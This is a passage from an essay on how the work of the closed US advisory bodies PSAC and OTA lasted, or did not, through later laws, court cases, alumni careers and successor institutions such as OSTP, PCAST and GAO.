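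The committee also seems to have used OTA's work without credit. Its report warns, without naming a source, that a test with 95% accuracy will label 47 innocent people guilty in every population of 1,000. OTA's example has the same number, but the committee left out OTA's assumption that 50 of the 1,000 are guilty.

Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in June 1988, and it is still in force. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, a guide for employers from the law firm Gray Reed, explains that employers may not require, request or even suggest a lie detector test, except when investigating a specific loss. There is a good case that the study influenced a law that has outlasted OTA by three decades.

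OTA's study is much less likely to have been necessary for the law. The American Polygraph Association (1988), introducing the new law to its members, described it as the result of more than 25 years of bills, hearings, claims and counter-claims. Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since 1973, and twelve states and the District of Columbia already barred most private employers from requiring or requesting the tests. The American Medical Association told the Senate committee that the polygraph did only somewhat better than chance. One supporter of the legislation quoted OTA in Congress, but only after quoting a House inquiry from more than 20 years earlier, which had concluded that there was no such thing as a lie detector. Congress would probably have restricted the tests eventually without OTA. The review may have led Congress to pass the law sooner, and it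 probably had more effect on which tests the law allowed.

The act did not protect the people OTA had studied, because it exempts federal, state and local government employers. The Energy Department was still screening employees more than 20 years after OTA's review. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that the department was moving to a "specific-cause" standard, which it expected to reduce the number of tests significantly. That standard is close to the distinction OTA had drawn, but it is unclear whether OTA's study influenced the change.

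### A centre for historic preservation

In September 1986, at the request of the House Interior Committee, OTA published *Technologies for Prehistoric and Historic Preservation*, a study of the techniques federal agencies used to look after old buildings and archaeological sites. OTA found a critical need for a federally funded institution to coordinate research, spread information and train people in new methods. Congress provided for one in 1992, and in 1994 the National Park Service opened the National Center for Preservation Technology and Training in Natchitoches, Louisiana.

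The centre's duties match the gaps OTA had found so closely that the study very likely influenced its design. But Congress might have created something similar without the study. The committee presumably asked for it because members already thought federal preservation work needed help, and preservationists had their own reasons to want a national laboratory. Over the years the centre gave out more than $9 million in research grants and ran courses on subjects such as conserving cemetery monuments.

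The centre still exists, but only just. Northwestern State University, which hosts it, describes an active programme of research, workshops and podcasts on its web page *National Center for Preservation Technology & Training*. The centre's own home page, the National Park Service's *Preserving Our Past for the Future*, is also written in the present tense. However, the National Park Service's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that the centre had $2.058 million in both 2025 and 2026, while its staff fell from the equivalent of seven full-time employees to three. The Park Service asked Congress for no money for the centre for 2027, placing it among cultural programmes that it called a lower priority and not directly part of its mission.

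In January 2026, the National Park Service's *Staff* page for the centre listed four people, including a former cathedral stone carver and a specialist in historic metals who runs the cemetery work. It listed no director, and a deputy director was in charge.

The administration does not seem to have singled out the centre. The Congressional Research Service's *National Park Service*, which compares the 2027 request with the House's spending bill, notes that the request would cut the agency's total staff by 18%. Congress can ignore the request. The new fiscal year began in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the centre has funding for that year.

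The polygraph act and the preservation centre are both embedded decisions, but the act is much more secure. It stays in force unless Congress repeals it, and a member who wanted to do that would need a majority in both chambers and would have to argue for letting employers use a discredited test again. The centre needs a new appropriation every year, so its opponents can end it by leaving one line out of a budget. Congress closed OTA in the same way, by ending its funding and leaving its founding law in place. Other things being equal, an adviser who wants a recommendation to last would do better to get it adopted as a rule than as a small programme.

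### Genetic discrimination at work

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. When the Federation of American Scientists opened its archive of OTA reports that year, its director of biology policy, Michael Stebbins, said that almost 17 years before the act, OTA had produced the first report raising the possibility of genetic discrimination at work. If Congress had gone back to that report, this would be the best example in OTA's history of a report being used years later.

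The evidence for this is thin. Stebbins praised OTA's foresight but did not say that anyone had used the report to write the law, and he was speaking for an organisation that was campaigning to revive the agency. OTA had also published a study of genetic testing and occupational disease in 1983, 25 years before the act. The early date makes OTA's foresight more impressive but its influence less likely, because Congress did not pass a general law in the twelve years that the agency remained open after the study.

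Congress explained why the law was necessary in the act's findings. It cited the state sterilisation laws of the early 20th century, the sickle cell screening programmes of the 1970s, and a lawsuit by employees of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which had tested them without their knowledge. The findings do not mention OTA. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first version of the bill in 1995, so someone may have cited OTA's work during the thirteen years of hearings and committee reports that followed. Even so, the events Congress listed are a more natural explanation for the law. By 2008 scientists had also sequenced the human genome, and members could see without an old report that employers might misuse genetic tests.

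So it is unclear whether this case passes even the first of the three tests, that people used the work after the body closed. OTA was right early, but that doesn't show that its work had an effect. To show that, a historian would need something like a memo from Slaughter's office, or a clause in the bill that came from one of OTA's options.

### The 1991 climate report in court

OTA's 1991 report *Changing by Degrees* examined how the United States could reduce its greenhouse gas emissions. The staff estimated that without new policies the country's carbon dioxide emissions would rise by about 50% over the next 25 years. They compared two packages of measures covering buildings, transport, industry and power stations. The moderate package would hold emissions to about 15% above their 1987 level by 2015, while the tough one would bring them to 20 to 35% below that level.

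Congress did not adopt the tough package. Emissions from energy use in 2015 were about a tenth higher than in 1987, which is close to what OTA had expected from moderate measures. The match is weak evidence that anyone followed the report, because power companies were replacing coal with natural gas mainly to save money.

In August 2015 twenty-one young people sued the federal government in Oregon, in *Juliana v. United States*, arguing that by promoting fossil fuels it had violated their constitutional rights to life, liberty and property. In *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, their lawyers, Olson, Cotchett and colleagues (2015), tried to show that officials had known about the danger for 50 years. They first quoted a general passage about the nation's natural heritage from PSAC's 1965 pollution report, then cited OTA's *Changing by Degrees* and a 1990 report by the Environmental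 Protection Agency. They called the latter two reports "plans" to cut emissions and stabilise the climate, and wrote that the defendants "never implemented either plan".

The young plaintiffs accused the government of deliberate indifference, so they had to show that officials knew of the danger. The reports helped to show this, and the failure to act on them helped to show that the government did not care. OTA's report was therefore useful to the plaintiffs partly because Congress had not adopted the tough package in 1991.

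Calling the report a "plan" overstates it, because its options included a package under which emissions would keep rising. OTA also worked for Congress, while nearly all the defendants were the president, senior officials and executive departments. Many of the measures would have needed new laws or money, which those officials could not have provided on their own. The report is better evidence of what the government as a whole knew than of a duty that any particular defendant neglected.

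According to Adams-Schoen's history of the case, *Juliana v. United States*, Judge Ann Aiken refused to dismiss the suit in November 2016 and recognised a right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. The government appealed, and in January 2020 a divided panel of the federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed. The majority accepted that the government had long promoted fossil fuels despite knowing they could cause catastrophic climate change. But the plaintiffs wanted a court to order the government to plan emissions cuts, and the majority held that the Constitution leaves such decisions to Congress and the president. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, arguing that courts could act when the government was backing a threat to the nation's existence.

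The plaintiffs then dropped the request for a plan and asked only for a declaration that the government's energy policies violated their rights. The appeals court ended that version of the case in May 2024, and on 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

The two reports were cited in *Juliana* but did not change the outcome. The plaintiffs largely won the argument about what the government knew, where the reports could help them, but lost because of limits on what judges may order. Even on the question of what the government knew, the reports probably made little difference. Olson and colleagues called them "only examples" of a much larger body of evidence, and a court could have reached the same conclusion from other government documents. Some of the youth climate suits that *Juliana* inspired, including one in Montana and one in Hawaii, have done better, but they concerned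 the conduct of state governments, which OTA's report was not written to advise.

### Has anyone counted the citations?

These four cases are a small, non-random sample of OTA's roughly 750 publications. People remember the polygraph study because a law followed it, and the federation mentioned genetic discrimination because it made OTA look prescient. A count of later citations in congressional documents, court opinions and scholarly articles would better show how often people have used OTA's work since 1995. It is unclear whether anyone has made such a count, or how typical these four cases are.

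A raw count of citations would not show whether OTA's reports still change decisions. It would give *Juliana* as much weight as a citation that changed a vote, and it would include documents that mention OTA only to regret its closure or that repeat its figures long after they went out of date. A better study would take a random sample of citations and record what each writer used the report for, whether there was a decision to be made, and whether the report appeared in the documents before or after the decision-makers had committed themselves. It would also compare OTA's reports with others of the same age on the same subjects, such as those from the National Academy of Sciences. Old reports from a body that still exists may fall out of use just as quickly, in which case OTA's closure would not explain the decline.

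Counting citations would also miss uses that leave none, like the Senate committee's unattributed figure of 47 innocent people. A count that started in 1995, when OTA closed, would leave out OTA's best case, the committee's quotation of the polygraph study in 1988.

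## Did former members and staff carry the work on?

Former members and staff are a promising way for a body's work to last, partly because they can answer follow-up questions about its reports. For decades after Nixon stopped consulting them, some of PSAC's scientists went on explaining to Congress and the public how missile defences could fail. But it is hard to tell how much of a person's later influence came from serving on the body, because able people tend to influence policy wherever they work. To judge this, we need to know what each person could already do, and whom they already knew, before they joined.

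### Garwin and missile defence

Richard Garwin had the longest career in government advice of any PSAC alumnus discussed here. Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025), in *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, list his later posts. He sat on the National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee from 1980 to 2023 and chaired a State Department board on the same subject. He also worked until 2025 with JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government. During Barack Obama's presidency he spent every other Friday at the White House science office, where staff saved for him the technical questions none of them could answer. All three obituary writers were his friends, and two of them chaired the arms control committee while he served on it.

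Most of what made Garwin useful came before PSAC. In 1951, aged 23, he designed the device for the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. IBM hired him the next year under a contract that let him spend up to a third of his time advising the government. In his Princeton talk *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin (2022) called that contract "essential" to everything he did for the government afterwards. He also met Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, on an air defence study in 1953–54, several years before PSAC existed.

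PSAC gave Garwin years of detailed, secret information about particular weapons. In March 1968 he and Hans Bethe, a physicist who had served with him on the strategic weapons panel, published an article on missile defence in *Scientific American*. Garwin later described it as a public summary of their work on PSAC's panels. Much of the panel's thinking was therefore public five years before Nixon closed the committee.

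Their case was simple enough for other people to repeat. Garwin explained part of it in a television interview, Frontline's *Richard Garwin* (2002). A long-range missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where light and heavy objects follow the same path. The attacker can put the warhead inside a foil-covered balloon and release empty balloons of the same size beside it. The balloons look the same on radar, and a small battery in each empty one imitates the warhead's warmth, so the defender has to shoot at all of them.

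This argument had mixed results in policy. The government built one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, but shut it down soon after it opened in the mid-1970s. According to Garwin, officials finally accepted that a Soviet attack could easily destroy the radars the site depended on. When Ronald Reagan proposed a much larger, partly space-based defence in 1983, Garwin and Bethe campaigned against it with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The government never deployed that system, but its cost and the collapse of the Soviet Union explain that at least as well as the campaign does.

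The idea has returned as Golden Dome, which Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, less than four months before Garwin died. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, object to it partly because of decoys and other countermeasures, as PSAC's panel did to the Army's system in the 1960s. They estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion in 2025 dollars on missile defence over about seven decades, and say nobody has shown that any system could stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Satellites that would ram missiles during launch are the most contentious part of the plan, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). The panel's argument has lasted, since a new generation of physicists makes it, but it has not settled the policy.

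Garwin's reputation even helped his opponents, the supporters of missile defence. In 1998 he served on Donald Rumsfeld's commission on the missile threat to the United States. He told Frontline he believed from the start that its sponsors in Congress wanted a threat to justify a defence, but he joined because he thought the country should know the facts. The commission reported that North Korea, Iran or Iraq could have a crude long-range missile within about five years if it made a well-funded effort with foreign help. The commission did not say this was likely, and it took no position on defences. Supporters of missile defence still cited the report as a reason to build one, and Garwin asked *The New York Times* for a correction.

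His work on plutonium had a more direct effect. Garwin helped to draft the arms control committee's 1994 study of what to do with plutonium from dismantled warheads. Two years later Bill Clinton appointed him to a joint panel with Russia on the same problem. Evgeny Velikhov, whom Garwin had worked with for years, led the Russian side. By June 1997 the panel had agreed on eight of the nine points in dispute. The two governments signed a disposal agreement in 2000, though Russia suspended it in 2016. PSAC had little to do with this, because Garwin had known about nuclear weapons since 1950 and the National Academy had organised the study.

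### What did PSAC add to Revelle's influence on Gore?

Roger Revelle, who led PSAC's work on carbon dioxide in 1965, taught at Harvard later in the 1960s, and Al Gore was one of his students. Gore later held congressional hearings on global warming and, as vice president, helped negotiate the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which committed rich countries to cutting emissions. The Senate never ratified it. Gore has often credited Revelle with introducing him to the subject, so Revelle probably did influence an important politician.

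It's much less likely that PSAC did. Hudson notes in *60 years ago today* that Revelle warned senators about carbon dioxide in 1956, a year before PSAC began. He had also hired Charles Keeling to measure the gas, and had raised the issue on another White House committee in 1964. Hart and Victor, whom Hudson quotes, conclude that Revelle used his place on a PSAC panel as one more chance to bring the science to policymakers. He could have given the same lecture at Harvard without the panel.

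PSAC chose people who were already eminent, so it rarely deserved much credit for their later eminence. It could give them access to secret information, as it did for Garwin, but Revelle's subject was not secret.

### Ashton Carter and the 1984 paper

Some people joined OTA much earlier in their careers. Ashton Carter was a theoretical physicist in his mid-twenties when he joined as an analyst in 1980. OTA was then working on the missile-basing study that Garwin advised. Carter left for the Pentagon the next year and then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

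OTA later hired Carter back for a single paper. According to the preface, he wrote it under contract, so he was no longer on the staff. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) examined lasers and particle beams that might destroy Soviet missiles as they rose. He concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy.

The paper provoked opposition. *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, an attack on OTA by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, suggested that the agency's reviews of Reagan's defence plans might have compromised national security. It also reported that Senator Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review OTA's operations. Congress kept funding Reagan's programme, but gave it less than he requested.

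Carter became an assistant secretary of defence in 1993 and worked on removing Soviet nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. He was Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, but it is hard to trace any decision he made as secretary to OTA. The Pentagon kept adding interceptors in Alaska under him, but those were meant for a few North Korean missiles, while his paper had dealt with a shield against thousands of Soviet warheads.

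OTA probably did more for Carter than PSAC did for Garwin, because it was Carter's first job in government and introduced him to defence policy when he could still have stayed in physics. But another office might have recruited him a year or two later. He left the staff 14 years before OTA closed, so his career shows what an agency can do for a young analyst while it is open, but not what happens to analysts when it closes.

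### Health technology assessment

David Banta's influence is easier to trace, because he took a method with him that other people could use. *Health technology assessment* is a way of judging whether a drug, device, test, vaccine or operation is worth using. The internationally agreed definition from 2020, in the HTA Glossary's *health technology assessment*, calls it a multidisciplinary process that uses explicit methods to determine a technology's value at different points in its lifecycle. In practice, researchers collect the existing trials, judge how well and how safely the treatment works, and often compare its extra cost with its extra benefit:

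(*cost of new treatment* − *cost of old*) / (*benefit of new treatment* − *benefit of old*).

If a new heart drug costs $3,000 more per patient than the old one and gives patients an average of 0.1 more years of healthy life, it costs an extra $30,000 per healthy year gained. A health service can compare that with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

OTA took up the subject in 1975, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked it how much justification the government should require before costly new treatments came into general use. The office hired Banta, a doctor, to start the work, and Clyde Behney joined him. Banta and Behney's (2009) own history of the programme, *Office of Technology Assessment health program*, singles out a 1978 report on whether medical technologies were effective and safe. The report divided assessment into four steps: choose which technologies to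 examine, test them, combine the results of the studies, and get the conclusions to people who could act on them. Banta and Behney had been so absorbed in the evidence that they almost forgot to discuss how governments should use it. They noticed this at the advisory panel's last meeting and added a short section.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, did not then pay for preventive care. In 1979 OTA calculated that a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia, was good value for older people. Merck, one of the manufacturers, took OTA's report to every congressional office, and Congress added the vaccine to Medicare. A critic then complained to OTA that Medicare still didn't cover the more important flu vaccine. OTA analysed that one too, and Congress eventually added it. Medicare still pays for both, so these are embedded decisions, though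 Merck's promotion of the report deserves some of the credit.

Banta left OTA in 1982 or 1983, at least twelve years before it closed. The *David Banta Award Policy and Procedure* (2025), from HTAi, the field's international society, dates the end of his leadership to 1982, while his obituary, *In Memoriam* (Oortwijn, 2022), gives 1983. He worked for the World Health Organization, moved to the Netherlands in 1985, and later helped to set up programmes or training in countries including Brazil, China and Poland.

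Banta, Kristensen and Jonsson (2009), in *A history of health technology assessment at the European level*, describe how the field grew in Europe. Sweden opened the first national agency in 1987. In 1999 Britain founded the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advises its health service on treatments. From 1994 to 1997 Banta led EUR-ASSESS, a European project in which about 100 people worked on shared methods. The project continued after OTA closed partway through it. Banta had found no suitable German partner in 1993, but a German federal agency had joined by the end of the project, and Germany set up a national agency within a few years.

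By 2009 about fifteen European countries had national programmes. A later network involved more than 300 people from 33 countries, and by then most leaders of the earlier projects had moved on. In January 2025 the European Union began assessing new cancer drugs jointly, under a 2021 law. The practice no longer depends on Banta or anyone else who worked at OTA.

The clearest link to OTA is its four-step framework, which EUR-ASSESS used to organise its work. But Banta led EUR-ASSESS, so this shows him bringing his own idea to Europe more than it shows Europeans discovering OTA's report. Demand for such work also had other origins. *Effectiveness and Efficiency*, a book by the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, helped to prompt the senators' request, according to *Assessing health technologies in a changing world*. Sweden had started evaluating medical technology in the 1970s, and the Dutch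 Health Council was already publishing similar analyses.

Benoit and Gorry (2017), writing in *Health Technology Assessment* from outside OTA's circle, collected 2,865 publications up to 2014 that used the phrase "health technology assessment" in the title, abstract or keywords. The earliest, from 1978, was by a scientist at the National Institutes of Health. The number published each year passed ten only in 1990 and reached 388 in 2014. Banta appears among the most influential authors and as a link between America and Europe, but his group of regular co-authors was among the smallest of seven. Benoit and Gorry think a country needs its own community of health researchers before the practice can take hold. Because they searched for a phrase, they may have missed people who used OTA's ideas under another name. Still, their findings suggest that Banta helped start a field that many others then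 built.

Banta and Behney say that early work at Harvard, in other federal programmes and in Sweden might have led to a similar result without OTA, although they consider the years OTA spent on the problem critical. That seems about right. The field probably developed some years earlier because of OTA, and took much of its early vocabulary from it. The United States benefited less than Europe. Its national centre for assessing health technology lasted only two years, and by 2009 the government had not replaced it.

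### Who left because OTA closed?

Several of OTA's best-known alumni left well before it closed in 1995, and two of them took their OTA experience to the executive branch. John Gibbons, who had directed the office since 1979, left in January 1993 to become Clinton's science adviser. Henry Kelly, later president of the Federation of American Scientists, moved to the White House science office in the early 1990s.

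Behney is a better example of what a closure does, because he succeeded Banta as an assistant director and held that post until Congress abolished the office. He later became deputy executive director of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academies, which also writes reports for the government. He still used his skills for public policy, but in an institution that worked differently. OTA's staff had the final say over a report and an outside panel only advised them, whereas at the Institute of Medicine an outside committee controls each study and the staff answer to it. Banta and Behney think OTA's arrangement produced better reports because the people in charge understood Congress.

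### Skills, reputations, networks and methods

Skills are the easiest thing for one person to keep, but their source is hard to identify. Behney could run complicated studies after 1995 because he had been running them for nearly twenty years. Carter spent about a year on OTA's staff, but most of his technical knowledge came from his training in physics.

Reputation mostly helps advisers who are already well known in their own right. When Garwin testified to Congress in 1970, he was a prominent physicist as well as a presidential adviser, so its members had reason to listen to him with or without PSAC. OTA's junior analysts had less reputation to gain from their reports, because readers remembered the reports as OTA's.

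Networks can move to another institution if somebody there hosts them. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Paul Doty* (2004), Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had served on PSAC, recalls disarmament meetings between American and Soviet scientists from 1965 to 1975. Garwin took part. PSAC's closure did not end the meetings, because their organisers had arranged them outside the White House. They faded after the Soviet co-chairman died and the Americans found nobody to replace him. The National Academy revived the idea in 1980 as its arms control committee, with Garwin as a member.

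Contacts made through advisory bodies sometimes have unplanned results. At a PSAC meeting in 1963, Garwin asked John Tukey, who later chaired the pollution panel, about the sums he was writing on a notepad. Tukey had found a much faster way to break a signal into its frequencies. Garwin connected him with a programmer at IBM, and their method, the fast Fourier transform, is now basic to digital communications. Garwin thinks his question made the method available a couple of years sooner.

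But senior officials could still refuse an adviser they knew. In the 1960s a PSAC panel under Garwin argued for satellite navigation, the idea behind GPS. Garwin took the idea to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, where Admiral Thomas Moorer told him that, given $50 million to spare, "I would spend it on a ship." In 1980 General Lew Allen, whom Garwin had known since Allen was a junior officer, tried to move money out of the GPS programme. The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, and his research chief, William Perry, restored it.

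Because the method is published, a health official in Latvia can follow its four steps without having met Banta, and can train somebody else to do it. But people seem to have mattered a good deal at the start, when Banta was travelling between countries and persuading governments to try it. Advisers who want their way of working to last should probably both write it down and spend several years teaching it elsewhere.

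### Why part-time advisers lose less

A PSAC member attended meetings on about 24 days a year, or roughly a tenth of a normal working year. Panels took more time, and Garwin could spend up to a third of his time on government work. But IBM paid his salary before, during and after his service, and his second term ended in 1972 anyway. Most other members had similar posts at universities or laboratories. When Nixon dismissed the members, they lost their access to the president and to some secret information, but kept their incomes, colleagues and research.

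When Nixon moved the science office's work to the National Science Foundation, most of the people who knew how to do it did not go with it. PSAC and the science adviser had relied on a dozen or so full-time scientists in that office, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*. Stever tried to recruit some of them, with little success. Many were bitter, and others thought that going from the White House to the foundation was a step down. Stever brought in a naval officer from London to lead the new policy office.

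Junior staff can lose the most when an advisory body closes. OTA's full assessments took so long that an analyst who arrived in the autumn of 1994 might have left a year later without finishing one. That person would have been looking for work at the same time and in the same city as the rest of the office, with no major publication and few contacts in Congress. An analyst who had arrived in 1988 would also have lost their job, but could have completed several studies and met dozens of outside experts by then.

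This doesn't mean part-time advice is the better career. Junior staff usually have more to learn from an advisory body than a famous physicist does, so a few good years there may change their later work more. But the body may close before they have had those years.

### The alumni nobody remembers

These examples are all people successful enough to be written about. Several hundred scientists served on PSAC's panels, and few of them had anything like Garwin's later influence. OTA had about 200 staff at a time and lasted more than twenty years, so it must have employed many hundreds of people. Carter, Banta, Behney, Gibbons and Kelly are at most about one in a hundred of them.

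The accounts also come largely from the alumni themselves or their friends, who may misjudge their effect. In 1991 Garwin organised a conference in Washington on how to put out Kuwait's burning oil wells. In a talk decades later, he said he still believed it had been instrumental in getting them all capped by that autumn. But in the same talk he quoted the Kuwaiti official in charge of the wells, who instead praised the conference for letting experts explain the problem to American scientists, which kept the scientists from wasting effort on it.

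A survey of everyone on OTA's staff list in September 1995 would be a much better guide. It would record whether each person was still doing public policy work one, five and ten years later, and compare them with people of similar age and training at the Congressional Research Service, which stayed open. Nobody appears to have published such a survey. We know that some alumni went on to influence policy, but not what usually happened to young analysts after the office closed.

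## What stopped when the bodies closed?

When OTA closed, Clyde Behney took what he knew about medical technology to the Institute of Medicine. But a Senate aide with a new question in 1996 had no OTA staff to call. The archive held only past work, nobody was updating its figures, and former staff had other jobs. They also needed an invitation, and sometimes a new security clearance, before they could brief a president or a committee in confidence, and in a crisis there may not be time to arrange these.

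The White House had a full science office again a little over three years after the old one closed, but Congress has gone 31 years without an office like OTA.

### The White House, 1973–1976

Nixon kept the title of science adviser but gave it to Guyford Stever, who was already running the National Science Foundation full-time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the security work went to the National Security Council, whose head, Henry Kissinger, had wanted PSAC out of strategy. Two weeks after Gerald Ford became president in August 1974, Whitehead (1974), a White House aide, sent a colleague a list of scientists for Ford to meet, including Roger Revelle, and warned that relations had become "a bit strained since we did away with the Science Adviser".

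The White House file with Whitehead's memo also contains the case for bringing the advisers back. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, told a House committee that Stever could not do two jobs at once, reported to the Secretary of the Treasury, and did not deal with defence. The lack of defence advice worried Killian most, because the armed services all had expensive weapons to promote and he wanted someone outside their rivalries to evaluate the weapons for the president. He said Eisenhower's defence secretaries had sometimes asked PSAC to do this.

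George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor under Eisenhower, thought agencies would go on favouring their own work unless someone in the White House with technical knowledge and no stake in the outcome could challenge them. His example was Project Independence, Nixon's response to the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, which began nine months after the White House announced the end of PSAC. The project was meant to end the energy shortage within about five years. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the planning, and more than half of the proposed $10 billion was for the commission's own projects, some of them very long-range.

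Both men had run the system they were defending. A science office also might not have prevented the problem. The Office of Science and Technology had written a report on energy in 1964, and the House committee cited it to Killian as good foresight that the government had failed to use. Killian admitted that no arrangement could guarantee officials would act on early warnings.

In June 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Killian proposed a new White House council with at least three full-time members and 25 or 30 professional staff. Killian also urged Ford to appoint an adviser without waiting for Congress. Ford chose to wait for a law, which he signed on 11 May 1976. The law created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with a single director instead of a council. Stever became its first director.

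### How the later advisers compare with PSAC

Nixon closed PSAC by accepting its members' resignations. A president cannot close OSTP that way but can leave it understaffed. Seven months into his first term, Donald Trump had not named a director, and 15 of the office's 36 staff were on loan from other agencies.

OSTP directors' access to the president also varies. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama gave their directors the additional rank of assistant to the president, which usually brings more contact with the president and allows the holder to refuse to testify to Congress about confidential advice. George W. Bush did not. The law requires the director to advise on national security, which on paper meets Killian's main objection. Clinton and Obama each had an associate director for that subject, but Bush had associate directors only for science and for technology.

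The closest successor to PSAC is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which George H. W. Bush created in 1990. Its roughly 30 members include university leaders and company executives as well as scientists. Evans and Matthews (2024), in *Public advocates, private advisors*, count some form of outside committee under every president since Truman, but not all of them had PSAC's standing. Ronald Reagan's, for example, reported to the science adviser rather than the president.

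PCAST finds it harder than PSAC did to advise in private, because a 1972 law normally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings. The first PCAST held 11 closed meetings in three years. Publishers then sued, and the White House had to release the agendas and minutes. It also published all seven of the council's reports at once in December 1992, a month before Bush left office. Over the next 16 years, the full council held only one closed meeting. Obama's council met in private more often, and the smaller working groups can discuss and draft in private under any president.

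PCAST is also easy to close. It exists by executive order, and the president has to renew it every two years. In 2017 the Energy Department, which had funded the council, told Congress that the council had dissolved. Trump later appointed a new one, and ordered another at the start of his second term. Evans and Matthews find that presidents have used PCAST both for substantive advice and for visible support of decisions they had already made, in proportions that varied by administration. PSAC's strategic weapons panel told the president every year that a favoured weapon would not work. A council that is partly there to provide support is presumably less likely to do that, though PSAC's independence did not help it survive.

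### Could other agencies do OTA's work?

Representative Ron Packard argued for closing OTA on the grounds that other agencies could do the same work. Congress could have made this true in 1995, when Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service. His plan would have cut about 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Henry Hyde, a fellow Republican, told the House that this would save money but "we do not lose the function". The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two agencies worked too differently and that a merger would harm the research service. Congress transferred neither the analysts nor their budget.

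Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Academies usually look for a recommendation that all their experts can accept. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of their options and decide for themselves.

In 2001 Congress told its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border-control technologies, and in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO published one on identifying people by physical features such as fingerprints. If GAO had already been doing OTA's work in 1995, as Packard claimed, Congress would not have needed a trial to find out whether GAO could do it.

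GAO made 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year, and published none between April 2005 and July 2010 or between September 2011 and July 2015. OTA's roughly 750 publications include many shorter papers, so the totals are not directly comparable, but Congress clearly had much less technology assessment than before. Congress also kept GAO's service small. In 2004 the House rejected $30 million for an assessment centre at GAO, and the Senate Appropriations Committee wanted GAO to take on only studies that the leaders of both chambers supported.

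Still, GAO could produce new assessments, which an archive cannot. In 2011 it assessed climate engineering, which Revelle's group had suggested studying in 1965, and in 2018 it published an assessment of artificial intelligence, which had changed almost completely since OTA closed.

### GAO's science office

In January 2019, at Congress's request, GAO set up a larger science office, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 staff to 70 by the end of that fiscal year, and eventually to as many as 140 if Congress wanted the work, which would nearly match OTA's permanent staff of 143. But the team also audits federal science programmes, writes guides on estimating costs and develops new auditing methods, so only some of its staff would be doing what OTA did. Two policy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, questioned whether an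 auditing agency would adapt well to studying values or distant developments.

In 2025 House members tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half, according to Roll Call. The attempt failed, but GAO officials had feared losing technology assessment altogether, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, a piece by CSRL, an advocacy group that wants OTA back.

For fiscal 2027, GAO asked for $860 million, enough for the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a November spending bill would raise GAO's funding by nearly 6%, about what it had requested. The science office has kept publishing, and in 2025 it assessed the effects of generative AI on people and the environment. It is unclear how many analysts it has now, or whether it ever reached 140.

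### The 2019 study and the attempts to revive OTA

Congress also ordered an outside study of its need for science advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, published it in October 2019. The study found that Congress had become less able to use advice as technology became more important. Committees had 38% fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981, and the number of hearings had fallen by 63% since about 1980, so more reports would not help much if nobody had time to read them.

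The study therefore recommended that GAO do more technology assessments and that the Congressional Research Service answer more quick questions. It also recommended creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor to help committees hire specialists and to watch for coming issues. The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA. One member, Michael McCord, later testified that revival was not necessarily a bad idea, but that Congress had declined to do it for 25 years and might not keep supporting a new office.

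Congress has not created the adviser's office either. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposed one again in a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*. The commission's companion draft, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would give GAO's science office permanent authority in law, which it still lacks.

Attempts to revive OTA began in 2001, when Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, proposed $20 million a year and found 87 co-sponsors. In 2011 Holt asked for only $2.5 million, about an eighth of OTA's last full-year budget, and the House refused. In 2016 it rejected the same sum by 223 votes to 179. The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House voted for $6 million. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports that 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again in May 2025.

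Congress has revived a closed body before. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies make rules and decisions, and in 2009 it restarted the conference with $1.5 million.

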